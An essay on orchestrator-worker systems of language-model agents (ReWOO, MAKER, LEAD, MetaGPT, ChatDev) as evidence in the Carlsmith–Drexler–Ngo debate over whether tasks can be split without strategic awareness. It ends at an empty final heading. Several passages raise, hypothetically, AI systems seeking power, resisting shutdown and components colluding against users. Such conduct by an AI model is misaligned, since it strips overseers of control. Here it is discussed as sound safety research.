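# Orchestrator-worker systems of language-model agents as evidence on task decomposition

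## The claim that large goals can be split into small tasks

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Since 2023 developers have increasingly run them as *agents*. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly using a tool, such as a web search or a file editor, reading the result and choosing its next step until the task is finished. In an *orchestrator-worker system*, one agent, the *orchestrator*, divides a goal into tasks and assigns them to other agents, the *workers*. Each worker carries out its task, and the orchestrator combines the results. Developers also call the orchestrator a planner, lead or manager, and a worker a subagent.

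These systems bear on a dispute about the risks of advanced AI, over what a machine has to understand before it can achieve large, open-ended goals such as running a company or curing a disease. One side holds that this competence comes with a broad model of the world, including who has power and what more power would make possible. If so, very capable systems will tend to have the understanding that a dangerous system would need. The other side holds that people can divide such goals into limited tasks and give those tasks to components without such a model, in which case the way people divide the work could itself be a safety measure. Both sides set out their positions before anyone was seriously building teams of language-model agents.

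### A conference as an example

Suppose someone asks an orchestrator to plan a two-day conference on flood protection for 300 people. The event is meant to get engineers and city officials, who seldom meet, to start projects together. The orchestrator splits the job into finding a hall, arranging lunch, inviting speakers, drawing up the programme, booking hotel rooms and printing badges.

The orchestrator then writes each worker a *brief*, meaning the instructions and background for its task. In the catering worker's brief, it might request three quotes for lunch on 12 and 13 June for 300 people, a third of them vegetarian, at no more than 25 euros per person. The worker looks up firms, writes to them and compares the answers. It then sends back a *handoff*, a report with the three quotes and a recommendation. The orchestrator does not receive the forty web pages that the worker read.

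One of the main reasons to build a system like this is to keep those pages away from the orchestrator. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its *context window*. The window has to hold the instructions, the model's own earlier steps, and the results of every search. A single agent planning the whole conference would soon fill its window with menus and hotel rates. In a system with workers, each worker fills its own window, and the orchestrator's holds little besides briefs and handoffs.

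The drawback is that a worker starts with only the information in its brief. If the venue worker learns that the hall has no kitchen, the catering worker keeps collecting quotes for hot meals until someone tells it. How much this matters depends on *coupling*, the degree to which the right way to do one task depends on choices made in another. The programme and the speaker invitations are tightly coupled, because each acceptance or refusal changes which sessions make sense, while badges and hotel rooms are loosely coupled.

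### Why competence might bring strategic awareness

The term at the centre of the dispute, *strategic awareness*, comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report on whether AI systems might one day permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, picks out systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, which means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They plan agentically, which means that they have objectives and use a model of the world to choose and carry out actions that serve those objectives. They also have strategic awareness. A planning system has this if its model of the world is broad and detailed enough to represent, fairly accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping various kinds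 of power over people and the system's surroundings.

Carlsmith offers two questions as a rough test of strategic awareness. One is about what would change if the system had extra computing power, and the other is about what would follow if it resisted people's attempts to shut it down. A strategically aware system could answer these about as well as a human can, and would use the same understanding when it plans. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo fails because its model of the world covers only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too. A text predictor with a rich picture of the world would also fail if it never used that picture to make plans. Strategic awareness comes in degrees. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces it with *situational awareness* when restating Carlsmith's argument, but that term is narrower, covering only a system's awareness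 that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in use.

Carlsmith expects useful systems to have strategic awareness mainly because it helps them do their work. A system is better at selling products at a profit, running experiments or pursuing political or military aims if it understands its situation, can deal with other actors and recognises the options open to it. Developers may also find it most efficient to train one system with a broad picture of how the world works and then adapt it to particular jobs, and training on internet text makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own position. Strategic awareness might even emerge unplanned as systems become more sophisticated. Carlsmith adds that it would be a substantial comfort if such systems were not uniquely useful, so whether large goals can be split into small tasks is central to the argument.

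*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs confined to computing answers for humans will be less intelligent and less economically valuable than AIs that act on their own. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that developers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them, because training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents.

Carlsmith is more hesitant than a summary of the argument suggests. People have often reasoned that if humans use some capability to do a task, an AI will need it to do the same task, and Carlsmith calls the track record of such reasoning quite poor. Self-driving cars, for example, have needed little understanding of the big picture, though one might have expected driving to require a lot.

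Carlsmith also considers a system in which four components automate the long-term planning of a company's chief executive. One predicts a plan's effect on earnings, one generates plans that should score well on that prediction, one predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and one breaks the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. None of them need be trying to raise the company's earnings within the law, but together they form a system that plans towards that goal with strategic awareness. So Carlsmith grants that components may lack the property but denies that the whole must therefore lack it. The earnings predictor could hardly do its job without a good model of rivals, regulators and customers, but it has no plan of its own to use the model for.

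### Drexler's bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case for dividing the work. Eric Drexler proposes that advanced AI will take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each perform tasks limited in scope and duration. He argues that people value AI for concrete services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every competence. A service that develops new services can meet new needs. The collection as a whole is then general, so no single system in it has to be a general-purpose agent with goals for the wider world.

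The argument draws partly on how organisations already work. A chemical company employs people in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. Drexler argues that managing across those fields overlaps only slightly with the knowledge within each. A single opaque system that did everything would have to reproduce the same structure internally, where nobody could inspect it.

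On this view, planning can also be split into small tasks. Drexler's example is engineering design. One component talks with the client, another turns the client's wishes into a technical specification, and a core process uses a library of earlier designs to generate, simulate and score candidate designs. No component has the task of improving the world at large.

Drexler adds two mechanisms that should keep components narrow. The first is optimisation. Developers who optimise a system for a limited task and try to save computation will tend to remove whatever the task does not need, leaving no spare capacity for plans such as world domination. The second is control of information. Information absent from a system's inputs, "in both training and use", will also be absent from its outputs. Some missing information can be inferred, but only within limits. For example, nobody could deduce a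 Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. A component also cannot pass on information it lacks, so the same limit applies to the systems it communicates with. Drexler thinks it natural to give each system the information relevant to its task and omit knowledge of general circumstances, which also makes it harder for components to collude against their users.

In Drexler's scheme, a system can have wide knowledge and still do a narrow task. His favourite example is machine translation, which improves with knowledge of human motives, sport, technical subjects and much else, but remains the task of turning one string of text into another. Humans can oversee the whole and make the high-level strategic decisions, because quality matters more than speed in strategy and a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options. Drexler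 admits that services coupled together might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems.

### The reply: somebody has to combine the pieces

The main reply, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), came within weeks. Richard Ngo wrote it after several conversations with Drexler and accepts much of Drexler's view. Ngo finds it plausible that AI services will replace humans at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly everything, but he disagrees with Drexler about what happens after that.

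Ngo's first objection is that many complex tasks cannot be divided cleanly. Ngo's example is writing the essay itself, which required keeping in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, and it kept changing during the writing. It is hard to see how one service could understand a high-level idea on behalf of another that does the writing. Ngo accepts that a capable system could have modules, but claims that modules whose roles humans specify, or can even understand, will lose out to structures that a system learns for itself.

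The essay example has some force, but it is evidence about how one human writes, so it has the weakness Carlsmith points out in arguments of this kind. Ngo's other objection, which does not depend on introspection, is that even if developers had a full set of effective, limited modules, somebody would have to combine them to do new things, and that seems to require broad understanding of the world. An overseer that allocates other services on a large scale would need planning ability and world knowledge, and it would probably have to run for arbitrarily long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it also pursued goals of its own, it could use the modules to reach them. A human may not keep the overseer's role for long, because once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive.

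Ngo sums this up as a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure that it is safe by itself, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo expects Drexler to answer that the overseer would also consist of limited services, and says that the real disagreement would then be how competitive such a decomposition is. Neither of them could check this in 2019, but people now run orchestrator systems daily, and an orchestrator is a modest example of an overseer in Ngo's sense.

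### What a worker may lack

"The big picture" can refer to several things that a worker can have separately. *Task context* means facts and decisions from other parts of the same job. *Goal understanding* means knowing what the whole job is for and what would count as success. Below, *big picture* means both of these together. It does not include *strategic awareness*, which is a model of the wider world, including other actors, power and the system's own situation, that is good enough to plan with.

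In the conference example, suppose the programme worker has ample task context, including every booking and every speaker's reply, but nobody has told it why the event exists. It may put the engineers' sessions and the officials' sessions in parallel rooms, which is tidy but separates the two groups the event is meant to bring together. The catering worker might understand the goal but lack task context. Its brief explains that the two groups should mingle, so it sensibly chooses a buffet over table service, but it orders hot dishes because it doesn't know the hall has no kitchen.

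A worker can also have both and still have almost no strategic awareness. It could follow every decision and serve the purpose well without any usable idea of what a sponsor might demand in return for funding, or of what it could itself do with control of the conference's bank account. The reverse case matters most for arguments about safety. The hotel worker is told only to find ten hotels near the station for under 150 euros a night, and it knows nothing of the conference. But it may run on the same model as the orchestrator, and that model has learned from a vast amount of writing about companies, governments, negotiation and computers. If asked Carlsmith's two questions, it could give a fair answer. The hotel task gives it no occasion to use that knowledge in a plan, so in practice it falls short of Carlsmith's definition, though it has much of what the definition asks for.

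An orchestrator can easily withhold information from a worker, and anyone can restore it by adding a sentence to the prompt. Withholding information is therefore different from the model lacking an ability, which no prompt can supply. A capable worker can also guess at what it has not been told. For example, any model that has read about conferences can guess that an order for three hundred lunches on consecutive days, a third of them vegetarian, is for a conference. Carlsmith notes more generally that a sophisticated system may infer strategically important facts from information that looked harmless to the humans who supplied it.

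Drexler's argument about information required its condition to hold in both training and use, and it soon stopped holding in training. OpenAI published the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and the field moved to *foundation models*, single models that learn from broad data and that developers then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* considers this shift the gap in the report, excusable given the date, and credits Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs where others had imagined one huge unified system. Four years after the report, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models had diverged far from anything the report anticipated. That seems fair as a description of how people organise AI work, but Drexler's model now offers a much weaker guarantee about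 what components know, because the builder of an orchestrator-worker system usually controls what a worker reads during the job but has no say over what the language model learned beforehand.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim about decomposition, that most workers don't need an overall view, is easy to confuse with the strong claim that no component needs one, including the orchestrator. Ngo could accept the weak claim and keep the objection about combining modules, since that objection concerns whatever combines them. Drexler's proposal needs something close to the strong claim, unless a human keeps the overall view.

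The best test of the weak claim is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one component to see what it contributed. An experimenter could run the conference job many times with the same model and tools, giving the workers only their briefs in half the runs and adding the purpose of the event and every decision so far in the other half. The weak claim gains support if the narrowly briefed workers do as well as the others, or better because they have less text to distract them, and loses support if they keep making mistakes such as ordering hot food for the hall without a kitchen.

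Success is stronger evidence when the tasks are tightly coupled, so success with the programme and the invitations would mean more than success with badges and hotel rooms, which was to be expected. If adding one sentence about the kitchen fixes the problem, the orchestrator wrote a poor brief and the weak claim still stands, because one sentence is far less than the big picture. A failure counts seriously against the claim only if the need for that sentence emerged during the work, so that nobody could have chosen it beforehand. Ngo's essay-writing example describes a task of that kind.

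A developer's account of a working system is weaker evidence than an ablation. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has run large coding projects with workers that receive no information about the project as a whole. This shows that narrow briefs can be enough, but without a comparison run, it doesn't show whether workers given more context would have done better.

The strong claim is harder to test, because an understanding of the whole goal may come from a person outside the system. Suppose an experienced organiser writes a conference plan in 400 fixed steps, and 400 workers carry out one step each. No agent in the system understands the event, but the organiser used an understanding of it to write the steps. A fair test therefore has to include dividing the goal. Builders could split up the orchestrator's job as well, so that one component picks the next task from a short list,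 another checks a handoff against its brief and another merges two handoffs. The strong claim would gain support if this system did as well on an open-ended goal as one whose orchestrator sees everything. It would lose support if systems kept failing until their builders gave some agent the whole goal and a running record of progress, and if performance fell again when the builders removed that record.

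Neither outcome would settle the dispute over strategic awareness, but the first would bear on it more than the second. If a job gets done with no component holding the big picture, then no component was planning strategically towards that job's goal, and Carlsmith's argument from usefulness is somewhat weaker. Finding that a component does need the big picture would give Carlsmith less support. An orchestrator may have to know what the conference is for and which rooms are booked, but that takes much less understanding than representing what would follow from gaining power over people. Evidence that it needs this further understanding would have to come from goals where other actors push back, such as when a rival event courts the same speakers or a sponsor threatens to withdraw a week before the opening. An experimenter would have to vary both the model and the prompt, since an orchestrator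 that has been told nothing about rivals and sponsors may already know a great deal about how they behave.

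## Workers that see only one step: ReWOO and MAKER

People tried working this way before anyone built teams of language-model agents. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, describe an experiment from the autumn of 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical problems in ten-minute turns. Each player took over notes and code that they had never seen, added to them and passed them on. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people in a row failed to remove a one-line bug, probably because ten minutes was too short to understand both the problem and the program. One player recalled documents so long that reading them took the whole turn. That player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step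 that required no understanding of the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Most players were new to the method, and Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with solo work, so the low score is weak evidence of what practised teams could do. The bug is more informative, because workers often need to understand the whole problem to find out why a solution fails, even if they can complete a self-contained step without that understanding.

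In a relay, every player has to work out what to do next. ReWOO and MAKER avoid this by setting the steps, or the rule for choosing them, before the workers start.

### ReWOO: a complete plan before the first result

In early 2023, language models usually used tools through ReAct, in which an agent writes down a thought after reading each result and before calling the next tool. In *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a language model called the planner instead receives a question and a list of tools and writes out every step before any tool runs. Each step names a tool and its input, and reserves a label such as #E1 for the result. Later steps can refer to that label, so the planner can say what to do with a result it will never see. Workers then run the steps and fill in the labels. A solver, another call to a language model, reads the question, the plan and all the results, and writes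 the answer.

One of their test questions asks whether the Speaker of the US House of Representatives in 2023 was older than the Speaker a year earlier. The system has the text of the 2023 State of the Union address, a web search, a calculator and a language model to call on. A plan could look like this:

1. Search the address for the Speaker of the House. Store the passage as #E1.
2. Ask a language model for the Speaker's name, using #E1. Store it as #E2.
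3. Search the web for the Speaker of the House in 2022. Store the result as #E3.
4. Ask a language model for the name in #E3. Store it as #E4.
5. Search the web for the age of #E2. Store it as #E5.
6. Search the web for the age of #E4. Store it as #E6.

The planner writes "the age of #E2" before #E2 is identified as Kevin McCarthy. The fifth worker receives only a search for McCarthy's age. It doesn't see the question or anything about Nancy Pelosi, whose age the sixth worker looks up. The solver reads that McCarthy was 58 and Pelosi 82, and answers no.

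Most of ReWOO's workers are plain tools rather than agents, and a tool such as a search engine can run a query without being told its purpose. ReWOO therefore supports the weak claim about decomposition, but in a case that few people would have doubted. It provides no evidence for the strong claim, because the planner has the whole question and the solver has the question and every result.

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct, using GPT-3.5 and the same tools for both. On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining several facts, ReWOO answered 42.4% correctly and ReAct 40.8%. ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question (tokens are the word fragments in which developers measure and price text), while ReAct used 9,795. Language-model services keep no memory between calls, so ReAct has to resend its instructions, examples and all earlier results at every step, and its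 total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. ReWOO makes one long call to plan and one to solve. Over six public benchmarks, it used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct and scored between 0.4 and 7.2 percentage points higher, 2.6 on average.

ReWOO looks less impressive when compared with the same model using no tools. GPT-3.5 scored 41.6% on HotpotQA with about 480 tokens when it reasoned step by step. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 80.6% by answering directly and 66.6% with ReWOO. The experiment is therefore decent evidence about two ways of arranging tool use with a model from 2023, but much weaker evidence that dividing up the questions helped.

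Surprisingly, a planner that never saw a result did at least as well as one that saw them all. This surprised Xu and colleagues too, and they read through 100 failures of each system. They found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. After one useless search result, ReAct would often try another tool, then go back to the first, and so on until its context window was full. ReAct ran out of context in 18 of its 100 failures and ReWOO in none.

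ReWOO's plans failed when they relied on a wrong expectation. In one example, the planner has a worker look up a person on Wikipedia and then has a language model extract the person's age from the page. If the page doesn't give an age, the plan has no step for handling that. The extraction call has to report a blank or make up a number, and its output goes into every later step that uses the label. In the Speaker question, a wrong name in #E2 would lead the fifth worker to return the wrong person's age, with nothing in its input to reveal the mistake. The solver is the first component that could detect the error, but it can't order another search. Xu and colleagues got better results by telling it to use the plans and evidence "with caution". Even so, unhelpful tool results played a part in 29 of ReWOO's failures, compared with 20 of ReAct's.

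They also made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO still scored 13.2%, presumably because its solver relied on what GPT-3.5 had learned in training. ReWOO was more robust than ReAct, but with broken tools both systems did far worse than GPT-3.5 answering directly without tools, which scored 37.8%.

Accuracy tended to fall as Xu and colleagues gave the planner more tools that the questions did not require. They looked at 20 questions that the system answered correctly with two tools but incorrectly with seven. In 17 of them, the planner had misused a tool, for example by searching the restaurant guide Yelp for a celebrity.

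Planning everything in advance works badly when the planner can't predict what the workers will find. Xu and colleagues give the example of a simulated household task in which the system has to put a vase into a safe. The room has twelve shelves, five drawers and various cabinets, and the planner has no information about where a vase might be. Its plan would have to cover every possible place, whereas an agent that chooses each step after seeing the previous result can stop searching once it finds a vase. Later orchestrators, such as Magentic-One, revise their plans as results come in.

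*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), published two months before ReWOO, describes a related design in which ChatGPT plans the tasks in a request, chooses a specialised model for each from the online library Hugging Face, and summarises the results. More recent pipelines often let workers see more. In one design from *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), each worker reads the original question, the full plan and all earlier outputs before performing its single step. A lone agent with the same budget of thinking tokens still did better. This suggests that giving every worker a full view isn't enough to make dividing the work worthwhile, though the result doesn't separate the effect of the extra context from the effect of the division.

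### MAKER: one call for every move

MAKER divides a task much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built it at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). In this puzzle, the player has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, because the player has to move the smaller stack out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller stack back on top. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

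Researchers at Apple had shown earlier in 2025 that reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed completely with a few more. A model that writes out the whole solution has to get every move right, so even an error rate of one in a thousand makes failure nearly certain over several thousand moves.

MAKER makes a fresh call to a model for every move. The prompt for each call contains

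- the rules of the puzzle and its goal, which is to get the entire stack to the third peg
- a worked example with three disks
- a procedure: if the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it alone
- the previous move and the current position of all the disks.

Each call must return one move and the resulting position, which goes into the prompt for the next call. The prompt doesn't include earlier moves or the number remaining. Meyerson and colleagues describe each call as an agent, although it uses no tools and stops after one answer. The orchestrator is a short program, not a model, that keeps the list of moves, counts votes and passes the position on.

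These workers see very little, but they have everything they need. In the Towers of Hanoi, the current position and the previous move contain everything about the past that affects the next move. The prompt also includes the goal, though a call could follow the procedure without it, and Meyerson and colleagues did not test whether removing it changes anything. MAKER is therefore good evidence that a worker can do without the history of a job when someone can compress that history into a few lines. Few jobs can be compressed so well; the state of a half-planned conference, for example, includes what a speaker hinted at on the phone and why the organiser turned down the cheaper hall.

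### Voting until one answer leads by k

Tiny steps also let MAKER correct errors with little compute. For each move, it queries the model repeatedly, counts each answer as a vote, and stops when one answer has *k* more votes than any other. If *k* is 3, a 3–0 vote settles the move, but at 3–1 MAKER queries the model again.

To calculate how well this works, Meyerson and colleagues assume that each vote is right with probability *p*, that all wrong votes go to a single rival answer, and that errors are independent. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The result is an equally long sequence that ends with the rival *k* ahead. The original has exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1−*p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. Since this holds for every such pair, it also gives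 the odds that the right answer wins the vote. Its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + ((1−*p*)/*p*)^*k*)

and for a perfect run of *s* moves it has to win every time, which has a probability of

(1 + ((1−*p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*).

The published formula also includes *m*, the number of moves per call, and its exponent is −*s*/*m*. When *m* is 1, the two formulas are the same.

Suppose the model gets 99% of moves right. Without voting (*k* = 1), it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. With *k* = 3, the odds in favour of the right answer on each move are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. Over 1,048,575 moves, the expected number of mistakes is slightly more than one, and the chance of a perfect run is about 34%. With *k* = 4, the odds rise to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of a perfect run to 99%. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by 99, so a task 99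 times as long needs only one more vote of lead for the same chance of a perfect run. If the model gets 99.9% of moves right, *k* = 3 is enough for a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

The same mathematics explains why Meyerson and colleagues want each call to make only one move. Votes count only if they match, and two long answers rarely match in every detail. Their formula for expected cost contains the factor 1/*p*^(*m*−1), where *p* is the accuracy per move and *m* is the number of moves per call. At 99% accuracy, that factor is about 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

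### The million-move run

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a sample of moves. Small models that don't write out long reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced ones and cost much less. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which made on the order of one error per thousand moves, and set *k* to 3. In two separate trials on the same 10,000 random moves, the model got no move wrong both times.

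MAKER then solved the 20-disk puzzle without error. With at least three votes for each move, this took more than 3.1 million calls. The shortest response that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce has 256 tokens, so the output probably came to more than 800 million tokens. They estimate that their choice of model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. They acknowledge that an ordinary program of a few lines solves the puzzle at almost no cost, but they wanted to find out how long a chain of language-model steps could become.

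MAKER also discards any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In the test data, responses beyond roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. One discarded response started from a misreading of the rules and went back and forth until it hit the length limit. The error rate was already low enough for a lead of three votes to suffice. Discarding these responses helped mainly because they tended to cluster on the same moves, where repeated errors could outvote the right answer.

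That nearly happened at move 10,241, which took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and many of the responses read one peg from the wrong end. They mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was actually disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of them then wrote disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other. MAKER compares the new position as well as the move, so it counted these as two different answers and split the votes for the same illegal move. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples. Although the million moves were nearly uniform in difficulty, independent errors were a poor assumption for this one.

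The experiment tested the complete system in a single run. It did not compare calls that saw only the current position with calls that also saw, say, the last hundred moves. The failures of models that generated the whole solution suggest that long contexts do harm, but those models also lacked the voting.

### Who supplied the steps

People, rather than a model, divided the task in MAKER. Meyerson and colleagues defined a step as moving one disk and, following earlier work, put the solving strategy in every prompt. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), MAKER "focuses on flawless execution of a known plan". A model could probably have supplied the strategy, since it is the one language models most often suggest when they aren't given one. This is less impressive because the Towers of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with a published solution.

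Giving a model the right strategy does not always make it reliable at each step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of coloured pieces on a one-dimensional board must swap places by sliding and jumping. They too put the optimal strategy in every prompt. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes the result less accurate on such moves. If a model is right 40% of the time and all its errors agree, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is three votes, and less than 2% when it is ten.

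Their remedy, also called LEAD, first prompts the model for one move. If the answers disagree, it prompts the model to write out eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before, and takes the votes for the next move from those longer answers. Writing further ahead can reveal that a move leads to a contradiction. The table gives the share of runs that solved the whole puzzle. Both methods used a lead of three votes.

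| Model | Pieces per colour | Moves | One move per call | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 pieces per colour and never with 15, so length was not the main obstacle. One move that the model consistently gets wrong is enough to ruin a run, because the next call accepts the position it receives. The difficult moves differed from model to model, which suggests that a mixed group of models might outvote some of these errors. These results count mildly against the weak claim, because the calls had the rules, the strategy and the full position, and still needed a slightly larger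 piece of the task, though eight moves out of 255 is still a small part of the whole.

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, come closer to an ablation, and on more ordinary work. They gave models written business procedures, such as how to classify dangerous goods or detect referral fraud, either all at once or one step at a time. In the second case, a server released each step in turn, so the model could remember what it had done but not see what came next. They ran 15,475 trials with four models. With one step at a time, the smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, gained 6.5 percentage points in accuracy, counting only right answers for which it had called at least half of the expected tools. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points, counting all right answers. Some of that loss consists of right answers that they had reached without following the procedure when they could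 see all of it. On one set of business checks, the models skipped the procedure in 31% to 49% of their correct answers when they could see all of it, and in at most 8% when they could see only the current step. Accuracy also fell on procedures with many branches, where a good choice depends on what comes later.

So hiding the rest of the procedure helped a weak model, slightly hurt the stronger ones, and made all of them more likely to do the prescribed work. That last effect is close to what Drexler hoped narrow tasks would achieve, and Meyerson and colleagues expect similar safety benefits from MAKER, including easier auditing and less collusion between workers. But a narrow prompt limits only what a worker reads during the job. As with the hotel worker in the conference example, the worker still has what its model learned in training.

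In all of these experiments a person had written the procedure. Meyerson and colleagues also tried having models divide the task, using multiplication of large numbers. One call proposes a way to split a problem into two simpler ones and recombine the results, other calls vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each simpler problem, down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, again with GPT-4.1-mini throughout. This is a better test of the strong claim than the million moves because no person wrote out the steps. It is still a small test, since the whole goal fits on one line and schoolbooks explain how to break it up.

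Voting itself becomes a problem when the goal is open-ended. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses majority votes, so it relies on units of work that several agents can do independently with comparable outputs. Meyerson and colleagues say their framework cannot yet handle inexact matches, an unknown number of steps, or steps of different kinds. Two calls that propose the same Hanoi move write the same three numbers, but two calls that divide up the flood conference would return lists with different tasks in different words. A program that counts identical answers could not tell whether both lists would work or both left out the kitchen.

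## Simulated software companies: MetaGPT and ChatDev

MAKER's workers didn't need the history of the job because a few lines described the whole state of the puzzle, but a half-written program can't be described so briefly. MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from the summer of 2023, deal with this by imitating a software company. They give language models job titles, such as product manager or programmer, and pass the work from one role to the next. Neither has a full orchestrator, because people decided in advance which role works when, and the agents divide the job only within that order.

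Both designs are now outdated. A single agent that writes, runs and corrects its own code can handle programs of the size MetaGPT and ChatDev produced, and builders of larger systems mostly use an orchestrator that creates tasks as the work goes on. The two designs are still useful as evidence because their workers received far more information about the overall task than the workers in ReWOO or MAKER did.

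### One small program in MetaGPT

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the documents from an example that starts with a one-line request for a Python app "such that you can draw an image with it". Five roles work on the request in turn.

The product manager reads the user's original request and writes a requirements document that restates it and adds product goals, user stories ("As a user, I want..."), a comparison with competing products and a list of requirements.

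In this document, the architect reads the request as the product manager has restated it. It then writes the design, which lists the code files, defines the data structures and interfaces that connect them, and includes a diagram of which part calls which.

The project manager receives the design and makes each code file into a separate task. The request reaches it mainly through the design.

The engineer gets the task for a file, along with the requirements document and the whole design. It writes the code, runs it, and checks any errors against those documents, retrying up to three times.

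The tester receives the engineer's code and writes unit tests, which are short programs that check whether individual parts of the code behave as expected. In this sequence, the code is the tester's only source of information about the request and the design.

The documents go into a shared message pool. Each role subscribes to the kinds of message relevant to its job and starts work once it has received everything it depends on. The architect, for example, follows the requirements documents and can mostly ignore the tester's output. Any role can also fetch other messages from the pool. Hong and colleagues added subscriptions because sending every message to every role would overload the agents. Each role also keeps its own memory, which the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of agent systems, describes as a list of messages.

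MetaGPT's engineer therefore gets both parts of the big picture, goal understanding from the requirements document and task context from the design. But the requirements document gives only the product manager's interpretation of what the user wants, and the design leaves out the alternatives the architect rejected.

The published example shows, perhaps by accident, how such editing can change the task. The user asked for a drawing app, but in the requirements document "the boss" wants a colour meter, a tool that displays the colour values of any point on the screen. The architect then designs a colour meter and notes that the requirement is clear. The finished program is a drawing app, so Hong and colleagues probably printed documents from two different runs. Still, an architect that relied on the requirements document could not notice such a substitution. The tester's file also includes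 a suggestion to move the code under test to color_picker.py, where it already is. A tester that hadn't read the architect's list of files might make this mistake, but the example is too muddled to prove that this was the cause.

### ChatDev's chain of conversations

In ChatDev, agents share context by talking to each other. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides development into design, coding and testing, and these phases into five subtasks. Two agents handle each subtask. The instructor says what it wants, and the assistant proposes a solution. For example, a reviewer might tell a programmer that a function is empty, and the programmer would send back a new version. The conversation ends when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

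Only the agreed solution moves on to later phases. In the drawing-app example, the programmer might learn that the executives had settled on a desktop program with a colour palette, but not their arguments against building a website. Qian and colleagues chose this design partly because models at the time had short context windows, and partly to keep old conversations from overwhelming the agents.

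ChatDev's workers see more of the original request than MetaGPT's do. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces ChatDev's role prompts, which give every role the customer's task, so the reviewer and the tester can check the program against it directly. However, ChatDev's workers get a less detailed design, because they receive a few decisions and the code from earlier phases rather than a specification of every file.

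A ChatDev assistant can also ask for missing facts. Before answering, it may briefly swap roles with the instructor and request, say, the exact name of a software library. Qian and colleagues call this communicative dehallucination. It means the first instruction doesn't have to contain everything the assistant needs.

### Results that contradict each other

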